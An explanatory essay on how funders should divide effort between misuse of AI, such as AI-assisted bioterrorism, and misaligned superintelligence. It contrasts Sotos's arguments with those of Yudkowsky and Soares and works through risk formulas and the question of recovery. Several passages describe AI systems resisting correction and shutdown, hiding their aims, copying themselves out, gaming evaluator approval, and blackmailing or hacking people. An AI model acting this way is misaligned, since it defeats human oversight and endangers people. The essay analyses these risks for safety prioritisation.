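# Dividing resources between misuse of narrow AI and the risk of misaligned superintelligence

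## The two risks and the question of how to divide effort

Research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) deals with two dangers that could match or exceed a world war in scale. People could use AI systems to deliberately cause mass harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or attacking the computers that run power grids. An AI system far more capable than any person could also act on aims that nobody meant it to have, and people could lose the ability to stop it. Charitable funders, AI companies and governments work on both dangers, with limited money and too few qualified people. How they should split their effort depends on facts about the technology, ethical views about the future, and how much effort each danger already receives.

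### Two scenarios

Suppose a handful of people want to kill as many others as they can. One of them has a biology degree, but none has worked with dangerous viruses. They use a general-purpose AI system, of the kind hundreds of millions of people use every week, to explain the published research and suggest why an experiment failed. They use a second, specialised program to propose changes to the pathogen. The group releases the result, it spreads faster than anyone can produce a vaccine, and tens of millions die.

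Parts of this are close to what existing systems can do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes a test in which OpenAI's model o3 beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. It also reports that some experts think novices still face large obstacles, since they must get equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures by hand. The increase in what a person can do with an AI system, compared with working without one, is usually called uplift.

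The other scenario requires a more capable system, but nobody has to intend harm. A company trains a system that outperforms its staff at research, programming, persuasion and nearly everything else, and puts it in charge of the company's data centres. Because training rewarded answers that human graders approved of, the system ends up aiming to secure approval by any means, which is close to the aim the company intended but not the same. It behaves well while people can still correct it, because a correction would interfere with that aim. Later it copies itself to computers outside the company, accumulates money and influence, and defeats every attempt to shut it down. People may or may not survive, but either way they no longer control what happens to them.

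Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for a loss of control of this sort. The system must have capabilities that could undermine human control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must have deployed it where it has the access and opportunity to do so. Experiments have shown small versions of the second condition. In one, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was right without making the answers right more often. In another, researchers trained an AI agent to fetch a coin in a game where the coin always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned to reach that place instead.

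The two scenarios can even involve the same weapon. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described a superintelligence that designs a plague and then recruits or tricks people into making it. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, compares this with malevolent people using specialised software to make the same plague. The microbe and the death toll could be identical, but the plague would serve a different agent's aims in each case, so the ways to prevent it would also differ.

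### Terms

A general superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Sotos takes this definition from Bostrom and contrasts it with what he calls a savant, a computing system that greatly exceeds humans in only one or a few domains. Savants, more commonly called narrow AI, include pocket calculators and programs that predict how proteins fold.

Misuse is deliberate harm by people who use an AI system as a tool. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims that its developers or users did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes the two by whether the user or the AI has the bad intent, because measures against hostile people do little against a hostile system with legitimate access. Its definition of misuse covers only users who act against the developer's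 wishes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also counts harm by states and corporations, which could include the company that built the system. This wider definition is more useful for dividing effort. Real cases can involve both misuse and misalignment, and the distinction has critics.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A recoverable catastrophe is one after which civilization can rebuild. Grey and Segerie classify the Black Death, which killed about a third of Europe's population, and the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people, as recoverable. They classify a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove as existential. The number of deaths therefore does not determine an event's class. A pandemic that killed half of humanity would be recoverable if the survivors could rebuild, and a takeover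 by machines could be existential even if it killed no one.

Writers use "existential" and "catastrophe" loosely, so comparing their claims takes care. Sotos counts any collapse of civilization as existential, even one from which people might recover. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of financial loss, far below what most writers on extinction have in mind.

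Neither misuse nor misalignment is recoverable or existential by definition. An engineered plague might leave too few survivors to rebuild, and a misaligned system might do serious but limited damage before its operators switch it off. People who disagree about the budget often disagree about the factual question of whether humanity would usually recover from misuse but not from misalignment.

### Two senses of "narrow"

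In 2026, much of the concern about misuse is about general-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. The term "narrow AI", which discussions of this topic often contrast with superintelligence, therefore describes only some of the tools a terrorist might use. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released models in 2025 with extra safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic did so because they could not rule out that their models had reached a dangerous level, although they had no firm evidence of it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a consensus statement in which international experts, meeting in London that April, warned that frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, is reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse.

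Specialised tools still matter. Researchers have used a biological foundation model, an AI model trained on biological data and adaptable to many tasks in biology, to generate a heavily modified virus from scratch, though one that infects bacteria and not people. Bengio and colleagues class such models as general-purpose because of that adaptability, so authors differ on whether the same program is narrow or general. General-purpose agents can also now operate specialised biological software for users who could not have run it alone.

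"Narrow" AI thus strictly means a system that exceeds humans in one or a few domains, but the term is also used loosely for any system well short of general superintelligence, including ordinary chatbots. The difference matters in practice. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can filter requests and close accounts, but many biological tools are free to download and can be used without anyone overseeing them. Of 375 such tools in one survey that Bengio and colleagues cite, only 3% had any safeguards. Money spent on chatbot safeguards does little to prevent misuse of the downloadable tools.

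Misuse remains a danger even after systems become general. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that a generally intelligent system that did exactly what its users wanted would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. In an essay that Gizmodo reported on, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines powerful AI as a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He lists "autonomy risks" and "misuse for destruction" as separate worries about that country.

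### What there is to divide, and who divides it

Money is the easiest part of the effort to count. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large American grantmaker, and the same person leads its work on AI safety and on biosecurity. Its post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It gave $30 million and $65 million to biosecurity in the same years, so AI safety received between five and six times as much. In 2026 it was on course to pass $1 billion for AI safety, and it had given more than $150 million to biosecurity by the time of the post, in about September. One grant that year, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation, was roughly as large as that biosecurity total.

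These amounts show how one funder leans, but they do not measure the split between misuse and misalignment. Security work on AI models can protect against both. Biosecurity covers natural outbreaks as well as attacks, and when Coefficient Giving invited biosecurity proposals in 2026, it listed both human bad actors and increasingly capable AI systems themselves as possible sources of danger. The charitable foundation that owns a large stake in OpenAI combines the two more openly. According to OpenAI, the foundation's "AI resilience" programme will pay for biosecurity and for independent testing and research to make AI models safer. Fortune (2026) reported that Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, would run it.

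In some parts of the field, skilled people are scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving says that staff time limits its work more than money does, and that the field has more promising projects than people to carry them out. A typical grant there now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, so a small number of people influence how resources are divided. Researchers also influence this when they choose what to work on.

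Managers of safety teams face the same choice inside AI companies. The Google DeepMind plan includes, under misuse, testing models for dangerous capabilities, training them to refuse harmful requests and protecting them from theft. Under misalignment, it includes supervising systems that outperform their supervisors and limiting the damage if a system has the wrong aims. Governments divide the attention of ministers, legislators and official testers. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues considered developers of general-purpose AI and governments, regulators and standards bodies most responsible for addressing AI risks. They considered users and the general public most vulnerable, and those groups have little direct say in how effort is divided.

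### The value of the next unit of effort

A natural rule is to divide the total budget between the risks in proportion to the expected harm from each. Saeri and colleagues describe the international risk management standard, ISO 31000, as giving advice of this kind. But a funder with a million dollars to place today controls only part of that budget, so what matters is marginal value, the good that the next unit of money or labour would do given what others already spend. If most of the suitable researchers already work on the larger risk, and the smaller one has promising, inexpensive projects that nobody has funded, the million dollars may do more good on the smaller risk.

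A common way to organise the estimate multiplies three factors. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed the approach around 2013, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective charity, sets out the definitions:

- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
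- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar (or extra person)

When the factors are multiplied together, the percentages cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. The last factor is large when current spending is small, because an extra million dollars is then a large percentage increase.

The product can reverse a ranking by size. In an invented example, removing risk A entirely would do 1,000 units of good, and removing risk B would do only 200.

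| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by removing the whole risk | 1,000 | 200 |
| Current yearly spending | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Share of the risk that doubled spending would remove | 2% | 5% |
| Importance (good per percentage point removed) | 10 | 2 |
| Tractability (points removed per 1% more spending) | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Neglectedness (% increase from an extra $1 million) | 0.1 | 2 |
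| **Good done by the extra $1 million** | **0.02** | **0.2** |

The extra million does ten times as much good on risk B as on risk A, though B is a fifth the size of A. But this result is sensitive to the assumptions. The two come out equal if someone who gives great weight to future generations values removing A at 10,000 units, or if spending on B grows to $500 million while each doubling still removes the same 5%.

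Under that last assumption, which economists call logarithmic returns, every doubling of effort achieves about the same amount. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that this is the usual pattern because people take the best opportunities first. Where returns stay constant or increase, neglectedness is a misleading guide. For example, if a field needs a minimum number of researchers before it produces anything, an extra dollar achieves little while the field is almost empty. For such cases, Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed a variant of the framework that replaces neglectedness with a measure of how existing work changes the value of additional work.

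The product is also easy to distort, even by accident. 80,000 Hours points out that narrowly defined problems tend to score better than broad ones. "Screening orders for synthetic DNA" will probably look better than "misaligned AI", and "misaligned AI" may look better than "all biological threats", only because of how the problems are defined. Importance and neglectedness must at least refer to the same problem. It would be a mistake to measure importance by every death a pandemic could cause, but neglectedness by only the money spent on countering AI-assisted attacks.

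Tractability is usually the hardest of the three to estimate because it requires forecasting what research will achieve. 80,000 Hours scores a 10% chance of solving an entire problem the same as a certainty of solving a tenth of it. This convention matters a good deal here because much work against misalignment relies on methods that may fail completely, whereas a stockpile of protective masks would almost certainly give some protection.

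The split therefore depends on how much worse a permanent catastrophe is than a recoverable one, how likely each risk is, and what extra effort against it would achieve. Timing also matters, because a risk that arrives first may leave less time to prepare. The split also depends on how work on one risk affects the other, which the simple product leaves out.

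## Two opposed arguments: narrow systems first, or superintelligence first

In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, argues that worry about superintelligence draws effort away from a nearer danger. He thinks resources should go first to countering the threats from narrow AI and from the destructive technologies that people can already use with its help. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the opposite view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the control of advanced AI for two decades, and Soares is its president. Bostrom made a similar case earlier in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book Sotos mainly writes against.

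Sotos accepts that a hostile superintelligence could destroy civilization, and Yudkowsky and Soares call bioterrorism a real threat. The two sides disagree about how much danger a superintelligence would add to a world where people can already do terrible harm, and about whether preparations could limit that added danger.

### Sotos's argument

Sotos begins by arguing that an intelligence cannot hurt anyone by thinking alone. He compares a disconnected computer to a patient with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely unable to move or speak. He calls the part that decides the central system, and the things it acts through peripheral systems. Nuclear weapons and biotechnology are peripheral systems, and so is language, because it can move people to act. On this view, the scale of a disaster depends mostly on the peripheral system. An asteroid could cause extinction with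 no intelligence behind it. Stalin had an ordinary human brain, but he used the Soviet security apparatus to kill a million people in 1937 and 1938, which he could not have done without it.

Sotos points out that dangerous peripheral systems already exist and that people control them. He thinks one person with the right resources could trigger a global catastrophe using either of two such systems, nuclear weapons or engineered plagues. For nuclear weapons, he counts two such people, the leaders of the United States and Russia, and the United States has spent decades on controls against an unauthorised launch. Biotechnology needs no heavy industry, and it has enormous public support because the knowledge that makes a weapon possible also cures disease. He expects the number of people who could misuse it to grow.

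Malevolent people do not need a superintelligence. With good specialised software (a "savant", in Sotos's term), they can use the same peripheral systems that a superintelligence would use, and can do so sooner. In his chart of threats, only "new inventions" requires a superintelligence. He gives this entry little weight because a superintelligence would not have to invent a weapon if people had left existing ones within its reach. That is reasonable while existing weapons are poorly protected, but if governments took his advice and secured them, new inventions would be the main route left.

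Sotos also claims that the narrow software must come first. A superintelligence by definition excels in virtually all domains, including biotechnology, so he infers that extraordinarily capable biotechnology software must exist before it, as one of its components. This doesn't necessarily follow, because a single training process could produce the biological skill together with all the others, much as general-purpose chatbots learned virology and programming from the same training. Still, the prediction has held up so far. In 2026 both specialised tools and general models can help with biological work, and nobody has built a general superintelligence. But the definition doesn't establish how much earlier the narrow software would arrive, and if the gap were only a few months, people would have little time to misuse it.

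Sotos concludes from these premises that resources should go first to the most threatening peripheral systems. He compares this to resuscitation, where a rescuer clears the airway before attending to breathing and circulation. He also wants social structures that make people less likely to attack, but he expects these to be harder to build. His conclusion also requires that the money would achieve something, and he is pessimistic about that. He expects biological attack to stay ahead of biological defence even when software helps the defenders, because a microbe can spread before anyone produces a countermeasure. If he is right, the danger is greater, but some of the spending he recommends would buy less protection.

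### The formula

To put numbers on the argument, Sotos reuses a model from an earlier paper on why astronomers have found no other civilizations. In that paper, Sotos (2017), *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, he supposes that N people or other agents are each able to end civilization, and that each has the same probability P of doing so in any given year. They act independently, and the first attempt always succeeds. The chance that civilization gets through one year is then (1 − P) multiplied by itself N times, and over y years it is (1 − P) to the power N × y. Setting that chance to one half and solving for y gives the median lifespan, the number of years after which civilization has even odds of having ended:

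median lifespan = ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P))

When P is small, this is very nearly 0.69 divided by N × P. Doubling either the number of dangerous people or the chance that each acts halves the lifespan.

Sotos sets P, the yearly chance that any one person able to collapse civilization does so, at one in a million, which he thinks is probably too low. At that rate, the median lifespan of a civilization is 231 years if 3,000 molecular biologists know how to collapse it, 23 years if 30,000 do, and 3.8 years if 180,000 do.

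A superintelligence raises N by one. If its P is the same as everyone else's, it shortens the 231 years by 28 days and the 23 years by less than seven hours. The loss is roughly inversely proportional to the square of N, so a superintelligence like this makes little difference in a world with many dangerous people. Sotos allows that a superintelligence might be much more dangerous than a biologist, and shows that an agent with a hundred times the usual P counts as a hundred people.

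Sotos bases his estimate for a very hostile machine on a 2008 survey of researchers on existential risk, who gave 5% odds that a superintelligence would kill a billion people before 2100. "To be generous", he raises this to 5% every year. Such a machine is equivalent to 50,000 people who each have one-in-a-million odds per year of causing such a catastrophe. Sotos thinks 50,000 such people are more likely to emerge, and to emerge sooner, than software that aims to kill everyone.

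### What the numbers depend on

Sotos does not add the superintelligence, with its P of 5% a year, to his own examples. Doing so changes his conclusion in most of them. With 3,000 biologists, it cuts the median lifespan from 231 years to about 13. With 180,000, it cuts the median only from 3.8 years to about 3.0. The table extends the calculation to other values of N that he mentions, including counts of people rich enough to pay for an attack at different assumed prices. Every row keeps P at one in a million for people and 5% a year for the superintelligence.

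| People able to end civilization | Where the number comes from | Median lifespan without a superintelligence | Median lifespan with one | Superintelligence's share of the yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | People and families with $50 billion | 29,000 years | 13.5 years | over 99% |
| 2,755 | People and families with $1 billion | 251 years | 12.8 years | 95% |
| 3,000 | Sotos's illustration | 231 years | 12.8 years | 94% |
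| 30,000 | Sotos's illustration | 23 years | 8.5 years | 63% |
| 180,000 | Authors of papers on genetic techniques | 3.8 years | 3.0 years | 22% |

The two sources of risk are equal when N is about 50,000. Below that, a single superintelligence of the kind Sotos describes is more dangerous than all the people together. The conclusion that superintelligence is unimportant therefore depends on N × P being large, which Sotos assumes but does not measure.

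One of Sotos's own examples illustrates the same point. If 2,755 billionaires each have a one-in-a-million chance of acting per year, the median lifespan is 251 years, but it falls to 4.2 years if just one of them has a 15% chance. He offers this as a warning about a determined billionaire, but the arithmetic is the same if the exceptional agent is a machine.

In another example, which depends on a different value of P, Sotos imagines that 3,000 unconstrained biologists create a 99% chance of collapse within 20 years, which leaves at most 1% for a superintelligence to add. But if each biologist had a one-in-a-million chance of attacking per year, the chance of collapse over 20 years would be only about 6%, and a superintelligence could add much more. To reach 99%, each biologist would have to be about 77 times as likely to attack. Likewise, a very high risk from superintelligence would leave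 little for human attackers to add.

The figure of 180,000 comes from the earlier paper. Sotos searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for scientific articles from 2008 to 2015 indexed under "genetic techniques". He found about 1.56 million author names, of which 179,765 appeared on five or more publications. He used that number as a maximum estimate of how many people could exploit a dangerous technique that nobody had yet described. In the same paper, he says that N should include only people who can both obtain a weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale. Publishing five papers on genetics is weak evidence that someone can do both. In the 2021 essay, Sotos nevertheless uses the figure for people who might be able to make a civilization-ending plague, while admitting that "sophisticated knowledge" has no clear definition.

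The years since then offer a rough test. If 180,000 people had each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilization since the essay appeared in August 2021, civilization would have had just under a 39% chance of lasting until December 2026. If they had already been capable of this at the end of 2015, when the publication count stops, the chance would have been about one in seven. Survival at those odds would not be surprising, so it does not rule out the figure of 180,000. With only 3,000 such people, the chance of surviving since August 2021 would have been 98%, so survival favours the smaller number by about two and a half to one.

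The formula is more informative about the direction of change. Raising the number of capable people from 3,000 to 30,000 divides the median lifespan by ten, and uplift from AI could do this. Sotos says that narrow software which substantially raised N would probably be the most dangerous software development on earth. This holds whether or not his starting figures are right, and it is a good reason to measure uplift carefully. Defences lower N, because a person whose attack would fail no longer counts towards it.

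The assumption of independence is also doubtful. People copy one another and join groups, and a published method could make thousands of people capable in the same week. A superintelligence fits the assumption even less well. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes an AI that can make many copies of itself almost at once, all coordinated toward the same goal. Those copies would be closer to one agent with a very large staff than to independent agents who each decide whether to attack, so "N plus one" does not describe them well.

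The formula measures the time until collapse, which Sotos defines as a loss of technology so severe that, for example, people could no longer send signals to other stars. Survivors might rebuild after such a collapse. His earlier paper also allows extinction as the endpoint, but N and P would then have to refer to extinction. Fewer people could kill everyone than could wreck civilization. Suppose that only one in ten of the 180,000 could cause extinction, while the superintelligence's probability stayed at 5%. The superintelligence's share of the yearly risk would rise from 22% to 74%, even without counting extinction as worse than collapse.

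### The case for superintelligence first

Yudkowsky and Soares would not accept 5% a year as generous. MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay they both reviewed, reports that the institute's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively. That is not a yearly figure, but if a superintelligence had a 90% chance of ending civilization in any year, civilization's median lifespan would be between three and four months, whether 3,000 or 180,000 people were also dangerous. Sotos's full formula covers this case, but his shortcut of counting an agent as many people does not, because it works only up to a P of about 10%. His earlier paper mentions the extreme, in which a single capable agent is certain to act and the median lifespan is zero.

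The first reason for such a high figure is that a system that carries out long, complicated tasks well has to keep working towards its goal when something gets in the way. MIRI's example is Stockfish, a chess program that changes its plan when the opponent blocks it but keeps trying to win. If a superintelligence had a goal its developers did not intend, people who tried to correct it or switch it off would be obstacles of the same kind, and it would not need to hate them to remove them. Almost any goal is also easier to reach with more resources and control, and people need many of the same resources to live.

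This is why MIRI thinks that blocking one route at a time would not be enough. A terrorist who cannot obtain a crucial material may well give up or be caught, but a superintelligence could look for another route or prepare several at once, and only one would have to work. According to Sotos, Bostrom thinks that the machine might be as far beyond people as people are beyond beetles, and that it would foresee and evade every defence they devised.

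A superintelligence could also invent weapons that no defender has thought of. MIRI imagines it as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as ordinary people and never rest, and so do about two hundred years of work each week. MIRI compares a war against such an opponent to one between a modern army and an eleventh-century one. It concedes that physical experiments would slow the work down, just as a car a hundred times faster does not make a shopping trip a hundred times shorter. But designers of space probes already get by with few physical tests because they plan carefully and run cheap simulations, and MIRI expects a superintelligence to treat every project that way.

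Sotos's point about locked-in systems offers little reassurance here. MIRI agrees that a machine buried underground with no contact with anyone would be harmless, but says it would also be useless, and companies build AI to have large effects on the world. According to the AI Frontiers summary, an AI could act outside its computer by, for example, paying people, blackmailing them or breaking into the systems that run infrastructure. One language model with an account on the social network X asked its audience for money to rent a server, and now holds more than $50 million in cryptocurrency.

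Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the effort going into each technology. On the website for their book, *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?* points out that investors are not putting tens of billions of dollars into making superviruses, and nobody pays supervirus engineers millions a year. AI companies do spend such sums on making their systems more capable. Sotos describes similar pressure behind biotechnology, calling the social forces "immense" and "irresistible". Both descriptions are fair. Nobody funds superviruses as such, but a great deal of money goes into medical research that could make them easier to produce, and investment in general AI also improves the software that a terrorist might use. The comparison shows that the money is likely to bring superintelligence sooner, but it is much weaker evidence that misuse will stay rare.

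Much of the rest of the case relies on analogies such as chess, which is easier for an AI than a takeover would be. A chess program can see the whole board and practise against itself millions of times, while an AI planning a takeover would have incomplete information and few chances to rehearse. In the discussion under *The Problem*, one critic objected to MIRI's claim that AI vastly outstrips people as soon as it can do a task at all, or very soon afterwards. In chess, mathematics and programming, this took years. A defender of the essay agreed that the wording was exaggerated. If AI systems of roughly human ability exist for several years before much stronger ones, researchers could use them to study the problem. One participant thought a three-year period of this kind would make a takeover about a third as likely.

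But a takeover may not require anything as extreme as MIRI's nation of scientists. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, argues that AI systems about as capable as people would already be a serious problem. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise think a system no smarter than a moderately gifted genius would beat humanity, because it could work around the clock and copy itself, while humans need 20 years to raise a new adult.

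### Whether there is a second attempt

Engineers usually make things safe by watching them fail and fixing them. Yudkowsky's main reason for treating superintelligence differently is that a bad enough failure would kill the people who were supposed to learn from it. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) takes several examples from space missions. In 1982 engineers sent new software to the Viking 1 lander on Mars to fix a problem with its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, which the lander needed to receive corrections, and NASA never regained contact.

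Yudkowsky expects a larger gap between tests and reality for superintelligence than for space probes, because researchers can safely experiment only on AI systems too weak to take over. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion, when a person who means to steal the billion would return the ten dollars. The gap already exists for space probes. Mars Observer failed in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Engineers think fuel vapour had leaked and built up during eleven months without gravity, a condition that no test on Earth had fully reproduced.

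Other alignment researchers accept that there may be only one chance with a system strong enough to take over, but they think earlier experience is more useful than Yudkowsky thinks it is. Comments under the post quote several of them from earlier exchanges. Paul Christiano expects to learn a lot from experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chance to improve their methods. Joe Carlsmith says researchers might catch systems attempting a takeover and learn from the attempt.

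Yudkowsky doubts that such lessons will be sufficient, though he does not claim that they are worthless. In the discussion under *The Problem*, a critic pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of conditions does not by itself show that a method will fail. A defender of Yudkowsky's position replied with a hypothetical in which two dozen things change between systems that are safe to test and systems that could kill everyone. Researchers might see early signs of twelve and correctly imagine six more, but they would still miss the other six. As one comment under Yudkowsky's post puts it, this is a disagreement about quantity, and his historical examples cannot settle how much would carry over from weaker AI systems to stronger ones. The examples do establish that success in tests is weaker evidence for AI than for a car or a toaster.

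Misuse differs in that governments can investigate and change their defences after an attack that fails or one that kills thousands. They could not do so after an attack that ended civilization, so Yudkowsky's argument about single attempts would also apply to Sotos's worst case.

Funders who put superintelligence first might spend on diplomacy and verification before alignment research if they accept MIRI's view of the danger. MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme could identify a solution that works, partly because too few people can tell good proposals from bad ones. It wants governments to track AI hardware, confine advanced work to monitored sites and build the means to halt it.

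### Whether hardening the world would help

Sotos calls it dangerous to believe that a superintelligence would get past every defence, because this could persuade people to leave peripheral systems unprotected. A superintelligence may never appear, in which case the protection would still work against human attackers. Even if one does appear, it might not be all-seeing, and high intelligence does not guarantee victory. Humans are more intelligent than venomous snakes, for example, but snakes still bite about five million people a year and kill a hundred thousand of them.

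Sotos also argues that a machine might become superintelligent in minutes and immediately devise a perfect plan, but still need time to carry it out. The plan could require things that do not yet exist, such as transmitters every thousand feet across the whole world, which somebody would have to make and install. He calls this delay a vulnerability window, during which human preparations could still thwart the plan.

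MIRI would answer that the machine can hide during this window. It expects a superintelligence to make itself undetectable or indispensable until it can strike decisively. The superintelligence could also choose a plan that needs few unusual materials. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the book's website, says that humanity has "essentially already lost" once a rogue superintelligence exists. This is a strong objection to any defence that depends on noticing the threat and then reacting. It is a weaker objection to measures already in place, such as strict controls on who can order dangerous materials, because these make an attack slower and more conspicuous even if nobody suspects one. Those controls could still fail against an invention that doesn't need the controlled materials.

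The idea of defending against a superintelligence has regained some support. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, a post on the EA Forum, describes an early experiment in which the side representing a superintelligence often won, and suggests that the result helped shift researchers from containment to alignment. The post also discusses a newer report from RAND, an American policy research organisation, in which researchers hypothesise that practical safeguards against a superintelligence are feasible. This is a hypothesis, not a tested defence, but it challenges the assumption that hardening must be useless.

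Yudkowsky also doubts that anyone would build the defences in time. In a comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, he points out that even Covid-19 did not lead governments to shut down gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, or to invest massively in fast defences. Sotos similarly complains that work on defensive biotechnology since the pandemic has been modest compared with the forces driving biotechnology forward. If they are right, the world is poorly protected against human attackers too, and a funder could find useful defensive work that governments have left undone.

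## How much worse a permanent catastrophe is than a recoverable one

At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to disagree. Civilization is only a few thousand years old, and Earth could remain habitable for another billion years. If the survivors of the first war rebuilt, nearly all of human history might still lie ahead of them, whereas the second war would prevent that future.

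The usual case for putting misaligned superintelligence ahead of misuse relies on a similar comparison, in which an engineered plague corresponds to the first war, or to something milder, and an AI takeover corresponds to the second. How much worse the takeover would be depends on how likely the plague's survivors are to rebuild and on how much the future is worth.

### The argument from the size of the future

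In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom estimated how many people could live if humanity settled other star systems. Each year of delay would forgo an enormous number of possible lives, but only a tiny share of the total, because stars burn for billions of years. An existential catastrophe would forgo all of those lives. He concluded that lowering the chance of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

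A paper he published in 2013 assumes a much smaller future, in which Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years. If each life lasts a hundred years, that makes 10¹⁶ lives, or ten million billion. Reducing the chance of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point would save a hundred million lives on average. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2023), uses this calculation as a leading example of how such estimates go wrong.

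Both of Bostrom's calculations assume the total view, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of the wellbeing in it, including that of future generations. People who reject that view can still have reasons beyond the death toll to fear extinction, such as the loss of future science, art and moral progress, which Parfit mentioned.

### Deaths plus lost future

A simple formula puts the two kinds of loss together:

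badness of a disaster = D + cV

D is the number of people the disaster kills, c is the chance that civilization never recovers from it, and V is the value of the future that would then be lost, measured in lives. c is 1 for extinction, and also for a machine takeover that kills nobody (D = 0) but permanently leaves people with no say over their future.

Suppose that an engineered plague kills 800 million people, a tenth of the world's population, and has a 0.1% chance of ending civilization for good. If only present lives count, the plague is about a tenth as bad as extinction. On the total view, which also counts future lives, extinction means losing Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives. The plague's expected loss is 0.1% of that, or 10 trillion lives, which makes it about a thousandth as bad as extinction. The 800 million deaths hardly affect this result.

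When V is this large, the plague is about c times as bad as extinction. A 10% chance of never recovering would make it about a tenth as bad, and a 0.01% chance about a ten-thousandth as bad. The deaths would outweigh the lost future only if c were below about one in 12 million.

The formula measures how bad a disaster would be if it happened, not how likely it is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly uses one probability for a catastrophe and another for avoiding a permanent loss once the catastrophe has occurred. It adds that people could also permanently lose meaningful control without a sudden catastrophe, through gradual changes in their institutions.

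### Whether survivors would rebuild

Opinions about c already seem to be pushing large and growing amounts of money and talent towards or away from work on collapse, according to *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse*, a research proposal.

Most writers who have studied recovery think it is likely. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) cites the Black Death, which killed between a quarter and a half of the people in the regions it struck. Civilization there faltered but did not collapse across the continent. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) likewise treats the death of 10% of humanity, the toll in the example above, as probably too small to change civilization's course permanently.

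Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, considers a much worse case in *What We Owe the Future*. The video series A Happier World summarises his chapter on collapse. If 99% of people died, 80 million would remain, about as many as lived in 2500 BC. They would be far better placed than people were then, with tools, buildings and machines to copy, libraries, and probably some engineers and chemists. Recovery could still take centuries. MacAskill worries most that people today are using up the coal that is easiest to reach, which survivors might need to industrialise again.

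In a draft on the EA Forum, Luisa Rodriguez estimated the chance of recovery for survivors who had lost both industry and farming and lived by hunting and gathering. Humans took roughly 250,000 years to reach technological society the first time. She expected the survivors to be between 3 and 90 times as fast because they would inherit books, materials and equipment. This gave a best guess of 100 to 3,700 years and a pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000 years. Based on how long the human genus has survived natural threats, she put the yearly chance of natural extinction at one in 870,000, which gave the survivors a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovering before a natural disaster killed them off.

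The calculation assumes that people would eventually rebuild an industrial civilization if nothing killed them first. Rodriguez had good evidence that they would redevelop farming, since several regions developed it independently once the climate had settled, but the industrial revolution happened only once. Some historians think that Rome or Song dynasty China nearly had one, while others think that eighteenth-century Britain had an unusual combination of coal, high wages and scientific culture. If recovery took the full 250,000 years, the same method would give about a 25% chance of extinction before it was complete. Rodriguez warned that parts of the draft were probably wrong, and she later came to think permanent stagnation more likely, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming difficult for a very long time.

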